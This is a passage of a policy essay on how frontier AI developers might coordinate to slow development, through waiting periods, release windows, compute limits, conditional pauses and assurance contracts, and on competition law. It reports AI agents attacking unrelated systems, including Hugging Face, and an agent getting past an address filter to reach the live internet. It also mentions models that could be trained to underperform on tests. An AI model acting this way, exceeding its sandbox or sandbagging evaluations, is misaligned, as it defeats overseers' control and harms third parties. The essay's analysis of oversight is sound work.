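*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* proposes collecting the money beforehand. A developer would put capital into escrow or a catastrophe bond and forfeit it for releasing a model without independent safety certification, even if no harm followed. The paper sets the ideal deposit at twice the cost of the catastrophe to one company, or $2 trillion in the example above, and acknowledges that nobody could raise it. But that figure assumes that a developer loses the deposit only if its model turns out to be unsafe. Under the proposed rule, it would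 lose the deposit for any uncertified release, so with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, a tenth as much would have the same effect. Even $200 billion is probably out of reach for most developers, though a smaller deposit would still discourage some early releases. These deposits would not stop a company that expected to gain decisive power over its rivals by releasing first.

In a rough comparison using Gan's model, the risk falls from 75 to 12 percent when speed no longer helps a developer win the prize, but only to 33 percent when each developer instead counts all the danger that its own research creates for the industry. If racing carries a 25 percent risk, however, developers slow down somewhat more when they count the full danger than when speed stops helping them win. Neither case includes harm to the public, which liability could also make developers count.

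*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives (2020)* compared rewarding safe developers with punishing unsafe ones in an idealized race. Either could make safe conduct more common, and punishment worked better under some conditions. Overusing these incentives could also hold back innovation where the risk was low. In practice, a penalty costs little when everyone complies, whereas a government that pays developers to wait has to pay again for every new model.

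## Agreeing on a common date or pace

A developer needs less compensation for waiting if its rivals have to wait as well. Developers could agree to wait the same number of weeks before releasing a finished model, or to release new models only on certain dates. They could also agree to slow the research that leads to new models, by limiting the computing power they use for it or the capability of the AI models that help them do it.

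### Scheduling releases

Suppose every developer has to wait six weeks between the end of training and release. Developer A finishes training on March 1 and developer B on March 21. Without the rule, A might plan six weeks of tests and a release on April 12, but then B releases first, on March 28, after one week of tests. With the rule, A releases on April 12 and B on May 2. B gains nothing by skipping tests, because it has to wait the six weeks anyway.

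A still comes out 20 days ahead, because it finished training 20 days earlier. The waiting period protects the tests but only partly removes the time pressure, because developers would now race to finish training. They might skip checks that they would otherwise have made during training.

A workable rule would start the six weeks when an outside evaluator confirms that training is over, and let the developer strengthen its safeguards after that without losing time. Restarting the six weeks after every change to the model would give a developer that found a fault a reason to leave it unfixed. But if changes never restarted the period, a developer could register a half-trained model to begin it early.

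Release windows limit all developers to the same release dates. Suppose new frontier models can go on sale only on the first day of each quarter, and training must end at least six weeks before. A and B have both missed the February 18 cutoff for April 1, so they release together on July 1. This eliminates A's 20-day lead, but users wait four months for a model that was ready for testing in March.

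Release windows resemble the batch auctions that economists proposed for stock exchanges, but the reward for being first is different. A trader who reacts to news first earns the same few cents however small the lead, whereas a developer earns more the longer it is ahead. Suppose windows are 13 weeks apart and a developer speeds up its work by a week. Then 12 times out of 13, its model comes out on the same day as it would have anyway. The other time, it catches an earlier window and gains 13 weeks. Its average gain is one week, the same as without windows. Windows therefore remove the reward for a small lead, but a developer that just misses a cutoff is delayed by 13 weeks. A developer with work left to do three days before the cutoff faces much the same time pressure as a student with an exploding offer.

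Monthly windows would reduce this, because a developer that missed one would lose about four weeks instead of 13. But more small leads would remain. With windows of any length, evaluators would also receive all the finished models at once, so somebody would have to pay for enough evaluators to handle the peak.

Neither arrangement stops A's engineers from using the new model to build the next one while they wait for July 1.

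### Slowing the research

The AI Futures Project tried to close that gap in *How to pace the US frontier*, which it wrote in about a week and calls tentative. The proposal reserves at least 70 percent of computing power for customers and at least 25 percent for published safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for improving capabilities. The group assumes that the safety research would improve capabilities as much as spending another 5 percent on them directly. The combined 10 percent is less than a sixth of the 64 percent that capability research received at the start of Larsen and Dean's example.

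A percentage limit slows every company but keeps them in the same order, because a company with twice as many chips may still do twice as much research. A company with enough money can also still race, though at much greater expense. To add 1,000 chips to its capability research, it would have to install 20,000 and use the other 19,000 for customers and safety work.

Auditors could check fairly easily how much computing power goes to customers. They would have more trouble distinguishing safety research from capability research, because many projects involve both. The AI Futures Project would therefore require companies to publish the results and most of the code from the share of computing power they set aside for safety research. A company that used this share to improve capabilities would pay the whole cost of work that benefited its competitors. But a company might also keep its best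 methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful. The group would start the safety share at 5 percent and raise it once the publication rules worked.

It also describes several ways around the limits. A company could sell an outside firm access to its model, have the firm generate training data with it, and buy the data back. The group would ban such purchases, along with training on customers' data. A company that expected a limit could stockpile training data. If the government adjusted the limits according to test results, a company might train its models to do badly on the tests, though auditors could probably detect this by giving the models some extra training.

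The group's most serious concern is that a fixed percentage slows progress mostly while models are still relatively weak. It would rather have the extra time later, when a mistake would be more dangerous and more capable models could help with safety research.

Limiting which models can be used for AI research fits that aim better. Under the group's version, only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could help with this research. The limit would slow research more as AI did more of it, so people who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly have less reason to object. The public would also probably get each new model before the company's own researchers could work with it, the reverse of the usual order.

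An age rule still favors whoever is ahead, since the leader's nine-month-old model is better than a rival's model of the same age. A fixed limit on capability would remove this advantage. If no company could use a model above a certain score for research, a company with a better model would get no more help from AI than a rival whose model only just reached the limit. The advantage would return whenever the government raised the limit. The AI Futures Project thinks one country acting alone could hold the limit constant only if the limit was fairly high.

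Both versions require auditors to decide what counts as AI research. An engineer might ask a new model to fix a program that sorts customer data, and later use the same program to sort training data. Exceptions for safety research would help safety teams, but other teams could exploit them by labeling their own work as safety research. The group would drop the exceptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade.

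The AI Futures Project would prefer that the government limit risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate how likely each company was to cause a catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum. In the group's example, the maximum is about 1 percent a month for each of three companies, or a 40 percent chance of catastrophe over about 17 months. The group says this falls short of aviation standards, but it estimates the risk at 75 percent if nobody slows down. A risk limit would reward a company for making its models safer as well as for going slower. But it would depend on the assessors' judgment, and the group warns that companies would pressure them and a hostile government could use them to punish a company it disliked.

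### From the July statement to the November essay

Industry support for pacing became public in July 2026, when 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

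On September 12, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, largely because it was helping to build its successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on safety.

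He proposed three steps but committed Anthropic only to embedded evaluators, a commitment that did not require it to slow its training. For the other two, he asked companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and asked governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian states.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed within hours, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026). *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported the same day that Altman also said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed, as did President Trump and David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) sums up the reaction in Washington as calling the idea a hoax.

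Even so, on September 29 Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, had agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. None of these dates determines when a company may train or release a model. The commitment to hire auditors matters for timing because a common wait requires outsiders who can confirm when training ended or how a company uses its chips.

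In October, Altman described to OpenAI's staff three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*. On November 22, Pachocki suggested measuring how far models had advanced by their perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next fragment of text after pretraining, the first long stage of training. OpenAI tests this on its own unpublished code and reports the logarithm of the score, called the loss, where lower is better. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems when it reached about 0.76. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would not go beyond an agreed level until their monitoring of AI behavior had reached a specific milestone.

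Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) on November 30. He asked for legislation based on five principles and described what Anthropic was already doing on its own. Four of the five have a voluntary counterpart that bears on timing:

| Subject | What Amodei wants the law to require | What Anthropic has done itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside evaluators | Employee-like access at every frontier company | Committed to this in September and has begun working with evaluators |
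| Using new models for AI research | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen | A wait of 14 days, as an experiment |
| Growth in capabilities | Thresholds that block training or deployment if safety has not kept up | Moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest |
| Testing before release | Tests by the government or licensed testers, who could block a release | Paused general releases of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve |

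His remaining principle is that a company should assess the risks whenever it starts training a frontier model or using it internally. Anthropic has also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model. It moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to safety and security, and more than 100 others are following, according to Parekh. Amodei describes these steps as experiments, so Anthropic can end them at any time.

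### How much time a 14-day wait buys

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of models separate today's AI from one that nobody can stop, and progress halts during each wait, six waits of 14 days would gain 84 days. On the same assumptions, waits of 60 to 90 days would gain 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

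The real gain from 14 days is smaller still. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. At that rate, two weeks without any AI would set research back by about a week. But Anthropic's researchers can keep using older models during the wait, so they lose only the extra help the new model would have given them. If AI comes to do nearly all of the research, each wait will set it back further.

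Anthropic's wait is less than a quarter of the minimum that Amodei recommends for everyone. Häggström thinks Amodei will not adopt the longer wait without a guarantee that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. If that is right, as seems plausible, the difference between the two waits roughly indicates how much competition limits what one company will do alone. Häggström himself thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop whatever its rivals do.

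The delay in pretraining is more substantial. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports Amodei's point that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay could be half of a three-month lead. Investors didn't seem alarmed, since Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent early that day, but the shares had fallen below their offer price the week before, so the rise may have had other causes.

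### The government's 30 days

The United States already had something like a common waiting period. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argued that the government's actions that month amounted to licensing in practice.

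As written, the framework does little to protect a company that waits from competitors releasing first. "Up to 30 days" sets a maximum, so one company could hand over its model a month before release and another the day before. A company can also decline to take part. Even if every company gave the full 30 days, each company's period would start on its own date, so the first to finish its model would still release first.

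In practice, the government dealt with Anthropic and OpenAI separately that summer, and neither company could know in advance how long its own wait or its rival's would last. By contrast, a law student or a gastroenterology program could look up the agreed date. In November 2026, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not give details about how the framework worked.

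The government could turn the framework into a common waiting period by requiring every frontier developer to wait at least 30 days after a confirmed end of training. This would remove the reward for skipping tests, but it would require legal authority that a voluntary scheme lacks.

### Who sets the pace and who gains

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. It was beating OpenAI, had just had two consecutive profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares. Trent is harsher, writing that the word "frontier" sounds statesmanlike but "functions like a moat".

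Whether a slowdown protects the leader depends on its design. An equal waiting period preserves a 20-day lead. A percentage limit on research favors whoever owns the most chips. Release windows cancel small leads, and a ceiling on capability works against the leader. If the leader reaches the ceiling three months ahead of a rival, and the ceiling then stays in place for six months, the rival has time to catch up.

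Amodei's thresholds would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so smaller ones could keep catching up. This counts against the idea that he simply wants to preserve the companies' current ranking. But a challenger could catch up and still not be allowed to overtake the leader, which would keep many of its customers in the meantime. Audits would also take a larger share of a small company's budget. A government could reduce these advantages by paying for the audits and setting the same absolute limit on research computing for every company.

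A better formula would do less to answer Karpf's question about who decides. Pachocki told MIT Technology Review in December that "we must establish a stopping point", but his measure is a score that each company calculates on its own private code. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that OpenAI's essay on perplexity and a later one by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, both omit outside checks.

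Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 that the companies' scores are not comparable. He also warned that if companies limited only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Two of OpenAI's older models, GPT-4o and o1, have the same loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index because o1 improved after pretraining. An agreement based on perplexity would treat the two as equal. Fishing regulators had the same problem when they limited boat length and owners bought bigger engines.

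Amodei wants a government agency to have the power to lengthen the 60 to 90 days, and does not claim the right to set the pace for everyone himself. He also wants companies to stay liable for harm even if they have followed the rules, a proposal Mowshowitz (2026) strongly supports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. If a developer could escape liability by waiting the required time, it would have little reason to wait longer when its tests were going badly. Until Congress acts, each company decides for itself how long to wait.

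### How the designs compare with the hiring reforms

The hiring reforms that lasted made an early deal nearly worthless, or covered a small group whose actions everyone could see.

| Design | Does it still pay to be first? | Can rivals see a violation? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common waiting period | Yes, but skipping tests no longer helps | Yes, once an evaluator has confirmed the end of training |
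| Release windows | Only for a developer that catches an earlier window | Yes |
| Percentage limit on research computing | Yes, at a slower pace | Only through auditors inside the company |
| Age limit on models used for research | Yes, after a delay | Only through auditors who review how staff use the models |
| Fixed capability limit on those models | Not in research, while the limit holds | Only through the same kind of auditors |

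Rules about release dates are most like the football agreement of 1992, because rivals can see a public launch. A limited release is easier to disguise, since a developer could call it a preview for selected customers. The rule would have to set the number of customers at which a preview counts as a release.

A developer that broke the rule would also keep the customers it won, whereas a student who accepted a rushed offer could back out until April 15. Large buyers could get a similar right through contracts that let them cancel a model released before its permitted date, without penalty, until competing models were released. An early release would then win fewer lasting customers, though it could still do harm.

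Limits on research are more like the hiring rules that failed, because most of what they restrict happens in private. The exception is the AI Futures Project's requirement to publish safety research. It discourages cheating much as the right to resign does, by making the cheater share its gains, so auditors don't have to prove what a company intended. The nine-month rule has no similar safeguard. A company that secretly used its newest model for research would keep the entire benefit, including a better next model.

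Anthropic's steps so far look more like the private equity firms' voluntary pause in 2025, which ended as soon as some of them resumed interviewing. As a further safeguard, Anthropic has evaluators who can report whether it keeps its promises, but they can't stop a rival from starting its next training run first.

An agreement also has to hold when something unexpected happens, which the gastroenterologists' first match failed to do. In AI, a company might privately make a breakthrough, or suspect that a rival had made one, and decide that waiting had become too risky. Regular publication of capability measurements would make such surprises less likely. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), from Don't Worry About the Vase, quotes Pachocki as acknowledging that publishing OpenAI's figures would help its competitors, but he thought shared safety standards were more urgent.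 Kaplan then published Anthropic's curve. The two companies test their models on different code, so neither can yet tell from the other's figures which is ahead.

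## Pausing on condition that rivals pause

When Anthropic postponed a training run in November 2026, its rivals promised nothing in return. A developer can make a pause conditional on a promise from its rivals, or only on what it finds in its own model.

A developer can promise to pause if tests show that its own model has a dangerous capability, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems. This condition is simpler than one based on rivals' conduct because the developer already has the evidence and needs nobody's consent, but it may have to stop while its rivals carry on. A developer that promises to pause only if its rivals do avoids that risk, but it has to find out what they are doing. A developer can also promise strong safeguards but reserve the right to weaken them if a rival is careless. Most of the clauses about rivals that AI companies have published are exemptions of this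 kind.

### A promise that waits for other signatures

In an assurance contract, each party's promise takes effect only once enough others have made the same promise. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter work this way, charging backers only if pledges reach the project's goal.

Suppose that developers A, B and C are considering a 12-week pause. A developer that pauses loses $1 billion of business to each one that continues. Pausing also reduces every developer's expected loss from a shared catastrophe. The reduction is zero if one developer pauses, $1.5 billion each if two do, and $3 billion each if all three do. Compared with a world in which everyone continues, each developer gains or loses:

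| | A developer that pauses | A developer that continues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One pauses | −$2.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Two pause | $0.5 billion | $3.5 billion |
| All three pause | $3.0 billion | |

Without a contract nobody pauses, because each developer earns more by continuing whatever the others do.

Now suppose A, B and C can sign a contract that takes effect only if all three sign. If B or C refuses, A is committed to nothing. If both sign, A gains $3 billion by signing too. So A cannot lose by signing, and it doesn't have to guess what the others will do.

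If two signatures are enough to start the pause, A and B can pause without C. They gain $0.5 billion each, so signing is still safe for them, but C gains $3.5 billion by staying out. Each developer would rather stay out while the other two pause, so all three may put off signing. If a pause by two reduced each developer's expected loss by only $0.8 billion, A and B would each end up $0.2 billion worse off than if nobody had paused, and signing would no longer be safe.

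If a pause takes effect only once every rival has joined, nobody has to pause while others continue, but one refusal blocks the whole agreement. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named countries and has never taken effect, because several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Most nuclear powers have stopped testing anyway, so a treaty can influence governments without binding them.

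The economist Alexander Tabarrok (1998) suggested that if too few people sign, the sponsor should pay those who did. A would then gain something by signing even if C refused. If everyone signed, the sponsor would pay nothing.

Even when signing is safe, a developer may earn more by breaking its promise. After all three have signed, C can earn $3.5 billion instead of $3 billion by secretly continuing. A penalty of more than $0.5 billion would remove that temptation, and so would a good chance of discovery. If gains build up evenly over the 12 weeks, and A and B resume work as soon as they catch C, ending everyone's gains, then C earns more by continuing only if it can hide its work for more than ten weeks. If each developer that continued took $2 billion from each one that paused, instead of $1 billion, C would need to hide its work for only about six and a half weeks.

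Some cases need no penalty. If a pause by two is worth only $0.8 billion to each developer, C gets $2.8 billion by cheating and $3 billion by keeping its word. C then only needs to be confident that A and B have stopped. This is the shared-catastrophe case from earlier, in which one holdout removes most of the benefit.

### The coordinated pausing scheme of 2023

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, combined the two conditions, so that a danger sign in one developer's model would stop the others as well. Their scheme has five steps:

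1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. Researchers analyze the capability, and developers put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume only when they meet set safety thresholds.

When a developer finds something alarming in testing, telling its rivals and making them pause too relieves the time pressure. Otherwise, a developer that tests thoroughly and finds a problem falls behind those that never looked, which gives everyone a reason to test less.

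Alaga and Schuett described four versions. In the voluntary one, only public pressure makes developers pause. In the contractual one, developers agree beforehand on when all of them will pause. In the third, a variant of the contractual version, one auditor tests every member's models, and all members pause if any model fails. The legal version requires developers to test their models and pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

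Public pressure would deter C only if it cost C more than $0.5 billion, which seems unlikely if C's customers care mainly about performance. A contract could set a penalty of that size. A shared auditor would shorten the time C could hide a breach, and a law would also bind a developer that refused to sign.

Since 2023, companies and governments have adopted parts of the scheme. At a May 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. METR found such thresholds in nine companies' safety policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to share information about threats and worrying capabilities. California's SB 53, passed the same year, requires large developers to report serious safety incidents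 to the state but does not require them to pause.

No developer has publicly agreed to stop because a rival's model failed a test. OpenAI's recent proposals come closest. In a policy statement, OpenAI said it would push for international approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop". It later proposed requiring developers to show adequate safeguards at each of a series of shared capability thresholds, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI has not yet proposed an exact threshold or a way to pass one.

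### What the companies have promised

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made the oldest and most generous promise about a rival. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. OpenAI would judge both the rival's values and its chances, so no rival could hold OpenAI to the promise.

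Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, based the decision to pause only on the company's own progress. It required Anthropic "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In October 2024, Anthropic added that it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, but that it would acknowledge the risk and press the US government to act.

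Anthropic dropped the general pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy set out the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable at each level of capability. The new one separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry measures in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

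An appendix lists two situations in which Anthropic will delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or that have roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

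Neither commitment covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, and that is the race people worry about most. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might pause in other circumstances, but it did not promise to. In July it revised the definition of a highly capable model so that, even if AI was greatly speeding up research, a model would not qualify as long as the overall pace of progress stayed level or slowed. The company had found the threshold hard to define in practice, which is believable, but the change also postpones the point at which its commitments apply.

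Google DeepMind and OpenAI each published a clause about rivals in 2025. In February, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own safety protocols "may depend on" whether other organizations adopted similar ones. OpenAI's April clause, which The Decoder reported, lets the company weaken its safeguards only if it confirms that a rival has released a high-risk model without comparable protection, announces the change, and stays more protective than the rival. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the policy containing the clause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

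| Promise | Condition about rivals | Effect | If the company cannot tell what rivals are doing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2018 | A responsible project is close to AGI | OpenAI stops competing and helps | It keeps competing |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | It keeps its safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Others do not adopt similar protocols | Google DeepMind may not follow its own | Unclear |
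| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards | It keeps its safeguards |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | All rivals are far behind, or all have contained the risk | Anthropic delays | It may continue |

The last column matters most because companies usually know little about each other's unreleased models. Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic needed evidence about a rival before it could relax its requirements, but since February 2026 it has had to delay only if it has evidence about all its rivals. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations has arisen, so the delays it promises may rarely happen.

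### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped work twice in the summer and autumn of 2026, both times because of what its own systems had done. It announced the first pause on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It paused because its agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test in July and because early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack capability.

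Right after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing any work that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It then reviewed each type of work to decide what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. This two-week pause was part of a longer, less tidy interruption. When OpenAI announced the pause, many jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold until smaller runs gave better evidence that the model behaved well.

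The second pause followed the September 20 incident. The agent was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filter that controls which internet addresses a program can look up. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it had assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet. The company stopped that training run, and later all other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models. It would restart only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and testers had attacked the system again.

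OpenAI restarted on October 1, with no live internet access for frontier training. OpenAI says the pause began on September 20, but Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI decided to halt development hours after a disclosure on September 25. If so, most of the work stopped for less than a week.

No rival is known to have paused in response to either halt. After the first, Anthropic argued that its safeguards already prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause, Axios reported. The claim may have been true, but outsiders could not check it, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in continuing. During the second halt, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

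OpenAI said that its security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it still paused twice without a promise from anyone else to do the same, and Condon reports that it expects to pause again. A developer can evidently stop alone for a week or two to repair a known fault, but these cases give little reason to think it would do so for six months.

### Checking that a pause is real

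A pause in training is much harder for rivals to observe than a delayed launch. Satellite images and electricity records can show that a data center is busy, but not what its chips are doing. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of the time attempting tasks, which uses the chips much as serving customers does. A developer that stopped training could also sell the spare capacity, and its electricity use would hardly change.

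Evaluators inside the company can examine scheduled jobs, saved copies of models and each team's computing budget, and ask engineers what they are working on. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four organizations that now do such work at OpenAI: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The arrangements include a secure workspace on site and procedures for talking with employees, settling disputes and publishing findings. Evaluators could still miss an undisclosed run on rented computers, or methods that researchers develop during the pause and use afterward.

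Evaluators also need permission to tell rivals what they have seen. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a good deal of confidential information, then approved what it could disclose. Such approval is reasonable for trade secrets, but in a conditional pause it would let a developer hide whether it had stopped work, which its rivals need to know. The contract could instead require evaluators to publish a short weekly statement on whether work had stopped, without the developer's approval.

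An alarm that stops one job can be sensitive. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a monitoring system that aims to alert OpenAI staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, or they must pause the training run or evaluation. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed for the work it covers.

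An alarm that stops the whole industry has to be more reliable than one that stops a single developer. Suppose five developers each have two false alarms a year, and each alarm leads to a one-week halt. Each developer loses two weeks a year if it stops only for its own alarms, but ten if everyone stops for every alarm. A developer that had fallen behind might also raise a doubtful alarm to hold up the leader. It would be better for an alarm to stop only the developer that raised it at first, and for rivals to stop once an outside evaluator had confirmed the danger.

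Somebody must also decide when the pause ends. OpenAI made that decision itself in October and announced it three weeks later, on October 23, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. A rival that had promised to wait as long as OpenAI did could have stayed paused for those three extra weeks. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, as 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练* reports. This is a good reason to have outsiders test the repairs before the restart, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI restarted too soon, since the flaws may have been minor.

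If every member had to agree to end a joint pause, a developer that was behind could prolong it to catch up. If each could leave at any time, the first to restart would probably prompt the others to follow, as happened with the private equity firms in January 2026. A fixed end date is safer, provided evaluators can extend the pause if the fault remains. All members would then learn of an extension on the same day.

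### Whether the condition becomes an excuse

Critics of conditional pauses can point out that some rival will always keep going. A promise to pause only if every other developer in the world does may never take effect. Amodei calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but Anthropic would also be the judge of that.

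The usual reply is that companies abandon unconditional promises under pressure. An Anthropic executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. But Anthropic gave up its promise before having to make a sacrifice to keep it. In its policy, the company describes a world in which one developer pauses for safety while careless ones press on, but acknowledges that this "has not yet arisen".

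That history also counts against conditional promises, because a company can rewrite those just as easily. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some observers concluded no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. This goes too far, since OpenAI did stop its own work twice that year, but both pauses were short and dealt with faults that had already embarrassed the company.

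A developer has no good reason to make a short pause depend on its rivals when its own model shows a serious fault. It is reasonable to make a pause of several months depend on rivals pausing too, but doubt about whether they are doing so should not be enough to end it. Once a contract to pause is in force, members should stay paused until the agreed date unless an evaluator confirms that another member has resumed. Each member could also put a deposit in escrow, so that quietly rewriting its promise would cost it money.

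## Competition law and agreements to slow down

A contract under which several developers pause together is also an agreement between competitors to hold back their products. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, has banned contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade" since 1890. Two developers that agree to test for six more weeks may be breaking this law, though either could decide alone to do the same with little legal risk under it.

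Customers who lose money because of such an agreement can sue for three times their loss. Suppose that 10 million people pay $20 a month for AI subscriptions, and a court finds that a six-week delay cost them a tenth of the about $300 million they paid over that period. They would have lost $30 million and could recover $90 million, far less than the $1 billion a developer stood to gain by being first in the earlier example. But business customers could sue as well, and prosecutors can treat the worst violations as crimes, with prison terms of up to ten years.

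### Automatic illegality and case-by-case review

Courts treat some agreements between competitors as automatically illegal, or illegal "per se". The standard examples are fixing prices, limiting output and dividing up customers. A plaintiff only has to prove that the companies made the agreement, and the companies cannot defend it by showing that it did some good.

Courts judge most other agreements case by case, under a standard called the rule of reason. The plaintiff must show that the agreement harmed competition. The companies can reply that it also helped competition, perhaps by allowing a product that none of them could have offered alone. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a milder restriction would have achieved the same benefit.

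No court has decided whether an agreement between developers to delay AI models would be automatically illegal or would get a full review of its effects on competition. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) warns that an agreement to restrict the first release of new models could resemble a limit on output, and so might be automatically illegal. An agreement to run the same tests, with no set release date, would have a better chance of a full review because developers could still compete to pass them sooner.

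A safety motive may not count even in a full review. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that engineers who had to bid low would cut corners and endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defense without asking whether the danger was real. Congress had already decided in favor of competition, and in the Court's view that policy "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad".

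AI developers who say that a race leaves too little time for testing are making almost the same argument as the engineers. To get around the 1978 decision, they would have to argue that safety benefits competition. They might say that customers cannot judge a model's safety themselves and would buy more if every model had passed a common test. That argument covers harm to customers but applies much less to harm to bystanders, who bear most of the damage from a cyberattack or an engineered disease.

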